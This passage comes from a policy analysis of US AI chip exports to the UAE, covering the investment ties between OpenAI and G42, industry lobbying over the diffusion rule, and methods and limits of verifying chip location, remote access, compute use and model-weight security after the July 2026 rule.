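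The fourth agreement was in energy. G42 is thus both the builder of OpenAI's data center and a distributor of its models.

OpenAI, in which MGX already owns a stake, is also seeking more Emirati money. In October 2026, UAE funds including MGX were discussing investing up to $10 billion in a $30 billion round, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI itself had set the valuation at about $1.4 trillion before the new money. In early November, regional funds were still discussing a round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

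At that valuation, $10 billion would buy about 0.7% of OpenAI but make up a third of the round. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027 at the earliest, so for now it depends on private investors more than Anthropic does.

OpenAI's policy on exports has changed little since March 2025. The company asked for wider access to American chips, and it now works under rules that give the UAE that access. Those rules do not include the test of democratic use that OpenAI proposed.

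### Microsoft, the other cloud companies and Nvidia

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, a year before Stargate UAE, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances on security and export compliance, and G42 reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

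When the Biden administration released the diffusion rule in January 2025, Smith said Microsoft could meet its security standards. By late February he was urging the Trump administration to change the rule. He objected mainly to the limits on how many chips American companies could install in middle-tier countries, which included Switzerland, India, Israel and the UAE. He argued that customers who could not count on a supply of American AI would turn to China, as many countries had done for 5G telephone networks. He did not object to security standards for the data centers.

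This criticism is narrower than a call for free exports, and it suits Microsoft's business. Large cloud companies can afford strict security requirements, which may even keep out smaller competitors, while a cap on chips directly limits their sales. Microsoft also has a $30 billion infrastructure fund with MGX, BlackRock and Nvidia.

Google also warned of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers" and of lost market share, according to Just Security. Oracle (2025), later a partner in Stargate UAE, called the rule "incomprehensible and unworkable". The company argued that DeepSeek's strong model, which had just surprised the industry, was a sign that the American lead was too small for chip supply limits to hold China back.

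Anthropic used the same company, DeepSeek, as evidence that the controls worked. It quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that the embargo on high-end chips was his company's main constraint and that Chinese developers needed two to four times as much compute for the same results. The two readings are compatible. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls covered them, so its success shows that a developer can do a lot with an early stockpile, while Liang's remarks suggest that later shortages held the company back. Neither reading is evidence about whether chips in Abu Dhabi would reach China.

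Nvidia opposed the rule from the day of its release, calling it misguided and arguing that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Chief executive Jensen Huang later welcomed the Trump administration's decision to drop it. Nvidia has a financial interest because it sells the chips. At the H100's price of about $23,500, the 500,000 chips a year in the reported US-UAE framework would bring in nearly $12 billion annually, and newer chips cost more.

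Microsoft and Nvidia, two of the diffusion rule's leading opponents, also invested in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, so they own part of the developer that defended the rule.

### Musk's objection and the approved companies

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, tried to stop the UAE deal from going ahead without xAI. He told G42 officials that President Trump would not approve the plan unless it included his company. The White House reviewed the terms and went ahead anyway. As reported, Musk objected to favoritism toward a rival, not to the dangers of putting advanced chips in the Gulf.

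Musk's company, xAI, later gained the same access to chips as OpenAI. Both are among the eight American companies that the July 2026 rule approved. MGX holds stakes in xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic is not among the eight. BIS did not explain in its Federal Register notice how it chose the companies or why it left others out.

The omission may have little effect on whether customers can use Claude in the UAE. Anthropic sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three can bring chips into the country without a license. But Anthropic would need a license or a place on the list to import advanced chips for its own data center there.

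## Checking how the chips are used and keeping leverage over them

Whichever companies bring chips into the UAE, American officials will want to know whether the chips are still in the building, who is using them over a network, what they are computing, and whether anyone has copied the models stored there. Officials can learn little about one of these by checking another. For example, an inspector could find every chip in place while a Chinese company was renting half of them.

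### Whether the chips are still there

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, thought it would be easy to check that the chips had not been moved. In May 2025 he said that "an auditor can just visit the data center and count server racks", according to ChinaTalk. At an Amazon event in June, he said that the racks are eight feet tall, weigh two tons and "don't walk out doors" (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*).

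Mowshowitz replied in ChinaTalk that a smuggler could pull the chips out of a rack and put dummies in their place without changing the count. He assumed the administration was planning better precautions, but he was worried by how lightly its AI adviser took the problem.

A more careful inspection can detect dummy chips by testing a random sample of trays. Nvidia's GB300 racks hold 72 chips in 18 trays, so the 35,000 chips in G42's 2025 license would fill about 490 racks, with 8,750 trays. If someone had replaced 1% of the trays with fakes, an inspector who tested 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The inspector would also need a reliable list of serial numbers, because otherwise the owner could replace missing chips with others from elsewhere. Even then, a visit shows only where the chips were on that day.

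Finding enough inspectors may be harder. BIS says in the Federal Register that it has an export control officer in the UAE. But in 2022 a former head of the agency told ChinaTalk that only two people were doing its site inspections in all of China. In July 2026 the agency's current chief said enforcement was understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

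Automatic location checks could replace some visits. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a reply that fast to a server in the UAE would show that the chip had not been moved to China. The check fails if someone extracts the key, and it cannot locate a chip that is switched off. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks for exported advanced chips. BIS did not make them a condition of approval in its July 2026 rule for the UAE.

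Satellites help with a different task, finding data centers and estimating their size. That will probably become harder if the UAE spreads the campus across the country and puts some of it underground. An underground hall still needs power lines and must shed heat, so a very large one would probably remain visible, but a small one could pass for an ordinary industrial site. Analysts would then have to rely more on export records to estimate the data centers' total size. The other checks would work almost as well as before because they do not depend on satellite images.

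### Who uses the chips remotely

Mowshowitz thought remote access was a far more likely problem than smuggling. Remote access is mostly legal. BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), so a company that cannot buy an advanced chip can often rent one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that want to get around the chip controls.

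The policy grew out of advisory opinions that BIS wrote between 2009 and 2014, according to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. In the first, BIS decided that a company renting out computing capacity does not export the data its customers produce with it. In the last, it decided that a company does not export software by letting customers run it in the cloud without downloading it. BIS based each opinion on particular facts and did not anticipate customers training large AI models on rented chips.

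Some rentals can still break the law. BIS (2025) warned that a company may need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider, or to support training there, if it knows the provider will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of a customer headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), and companies may not deliberately avoid finding out. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, even if the company has not violated the export rules. But these controls do not stop a Chinese company from training an ordinary commercial model in Abu Dhabi.

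The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS go further. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. It was still listed as a bill on June 25 in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports it. Latham & Watkins reads the bill as covering American-made items wherever they are, which would include chips in the UAE. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which chips and customers need a license.

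In practice, the main tool is a customer check. The cloud provider confirms who the customer is, who owns it and who is paying, then records who connects and from where. This works against a Chinese company that applies under its own name, but less well against a shell company in a third country or a customer who quietly resells access.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted Chinese customers to have some access to American chips, partly because customers who rent the chips remain dependent on them. They proposed barring these customers from training advanced models and from military or intelligence work. These limits would be harder to enforce than a full ban, because the provider would have to know what its customers were computing as well as who they were.

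### What the chips compute

A data center operator can learn a lot about how its chips are used from its own meters. A large training run keeps the chips steadily busy for weeks, while the load from running a finished model rises and falls with user demand. G42 monitors its data centers in real time and could notice changes in compute use that suggest a customer is building a worryingly large model, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

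These signals are less reliable against a customer who knows about them. The customer could split a training run into smaller jobs, though this would make it less efficient. Developers also train models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts, and much of that work looks like ordinary inference. Occasional inspections are unlikely to catch a run in progress. The first phase of Stargate UAE could pass the diffusion rule's threshold for frontier training in perhaps two weeks, so an inspector who came every three months could miss the whole run.

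Even complete records of chip activity would not show what a model is for, since a model for designing weapons might produce much the same records as one for designing medicines. American ownership would help only partly because, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out, US companies also have limited knowledge of how customers use their chips.

For a stronger check, a developer could save copies of the model during training, along with the data and code. An inspector could then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether each one produced the next saved copy. This would be good evidence that the declared run happened as described. It would not rule out an undeclared run on other chips, and the developer would have to show an outsider some of its most valuable secrets.

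In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways governments could check one another's large-scale AI work, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on staff, such as whistleblower programs. Anyone cheating would have to get past several of these at once. But many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been stress-tested. For now, Washington has to rely mostly on inspections, customer checks and the operator's logs, all of which require cooperation from the companies in Abu Dhabi.

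### Whether the model weights are safe

A data center needs a copy of a model's weights to run it, so keeping frontier training in the United States would not remove the risk of theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under 15 minutes. Theft is also hard to notice because, unlike with a stolen chip, the owner still has the original, and copying leaves at most a trace in the logs.

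The operator therefore has to prevent theft rather than look for it afterwards. It can limit how much data leaves the servers, encrypt the weights and restrict who gets near the machines. According to Semafor, G42 uses military-level encryption and does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centers. It also keeps the servers physically separate from the cooling systems and security cameras, so that hackers cannot easily get in through them. These measures would protect better against outside attackers than against the UAE government, which has authority over the buildings and the people in them.

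Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted large sites to follow the US National Security Agency's guidance on AI systems and to match the security of federal contractors that handle unclassified data. That is a modest standard for protecting model weights, which a foreign intelligence service would badly want. According to Just Security, the July 2026 rule may make theft harder to prevent, because the US government can now see less of what happens in the Gulf and has less legal authority there. Since BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, developers have largely decided for themselves whether to send their weights to Abu Dhabi.

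### G42's assurance framework

G42 has offered to do much of the checking itself. In February 2026, it announced "its intent to develop and implement" a framework that would verify where its American chips are, continuously show who controls them and what use is authorized, and track computing work cryptographically. A monitoring system called the common operating picture would combine the results. The chips would run inside G42's Regulated Technology Environment, a secure computing setup with staff screening, access controls and constant logging.

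Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was misusing G42's clusters. But he called it a voluntary pilot, according to Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*.

It is less clear how much of this works yet. After a joint meeting in March, the State Department called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the common operating picture a pilot but describes it as already tracking every "token" and workload. Tokens here are presumably the small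 pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so counting them would show how heavily a customer uses a model but not who is behind the account.

G42 would also run the system that produces the evidence about its own conduct. That evidence would be much more convincing if American inspectors could compare the reports with what they found in the racks. After the July rule, G42 said it remained committed to "maintaining rigorous safeguards", but BIS did not make the new framework a condition of approval. G42 has a reason to keep its promises for now, because BIS considers a company's compliance record when deciding on applications, and G42 may soon have to apply.

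### How quickly a cutoff would hurt

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the United States' strongest response to a violation would be to threaten to refuse future export licenses, because AI chips last only three to five years. According to CSIS, the Biden administration had similarly assumed that foreign governments would accept conditions on each license to get the best American technology.

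The effect of a refusal depends on how long the chips last and when their owner bought them. The table shows the share of chips still in use after a cutoff, assuming each chip runs for its full expected life.

| Years after cutoff | Five-year life, even purchases | Three-year life, even purchases | Five-year life, all chips new at cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% | 100% |
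| 3 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If chips last five years and are bought at a steady rate, a fifth of the stock retires each year, so more than half would still be running two years later. Stargate UAE will be closer to the last column because all its chips will be fairly new. Epoch AI expects the first phase to open in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028. On that schedule, if the United States then refused to send any more chips, the site would keep those already installed and would not start losing them to age until the end of 2031.

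Falling behind rivals would hurt a site sooner than chip failures would. If rival developers doubled their compute every year, a site that had matched them when its supply of new chips was cut off would have a quarter of their compute after two years, even with every chip still working. That would seriously harm a company trying to train frontier models, but it would matter much less to a government that wanted the chips for surveillance or intelligence analysis.

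### What the July 2026 rule did to American leverage

Since July 2026, G42 has not needed a license for new chips, so the US government has no application to refuse. Just Security argued that the rule change also immediately ended limits on China's remote access to data centers in the UAE, because the government had set those limits through conditions in export licenses that no longer applied.

A shipment is exempt only if "all end users" are approved entities, and no Chinese company is on the list. This would stop G42 from renting license-free chips to a Chinese company if cloud customers count as end users. It seems more likely that "end user" means the company operating the chips, though BIS does not settle the point in the Federal Register. BIS does not regard cloud services as exports. And if cloud customers counted, G42 also could not use the chips to serve an Emirati bank or a state-owned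 oil company, and Microsoft could not serve most of its customers in the country.

Just Security is probably right about new shipments, but its phrase "near-unfettered" overstates G42's access. BIS still controls exports for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, and it can punish companies that evade the rules or help others evade them. Buyers outside the approved list, including a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai, still need a license.

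Chinese companies could already rent advanced chips in other countries, including the United States. The licenses had held the UAE to a stricter standard than the general one, and the new rule narrowed the difference. Critics worry about the scale. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warned in The Edge Singapore that the UAE would become one of the world's most important AI compute hubs and "a backdoor for China". The risk would be greatest if G42 had many chips to rent out while they were scarce elsewhere.

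Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed this kind of criticism, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" and saying the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

A closer partnership plausibly improves oversight. BIS says it works closely with UAE authorities to watch for diversion, and Helberg told Congress that the UAE had tried to address American concerns about transactions involving China. Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American owners, which Just Security agrees would give Washington greater oversight. However, this cooperation depends on the UAE continuing to want it, whereas the reporting conditions in G42's earlier license gave Washington a right to information.

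Washington still has some control over new chips. The approvals of G42 and Core42 lapse in April 2027 unless BIS acts. The Next Web argues that no operator can plan a multi-gigawatt project around access it has to keep winning. BIS issued the rule without a public comment period and could presumably tighten it just as quickly. But the approved American companies could continue to bring in chips for their own use even if G42 lost its status.

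The UAE could gain leverage of its own. CEPA warned that if American companies came to depend on Gulf energy to train their models, the Saudis and Emiratis would have immense long-term influence. In ChinaTalk, Mowshowitz compared the situation to that of a bank that has lent one customer so much that a default becomes the bank's problem. Once OpenAI relied on a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, a dispute that shut the site down would hurt OpenAI and its users as well as G42. Washington would risk less by making a threat while the site is small, and the first buildings are due to open only months before G42's approval runs out.
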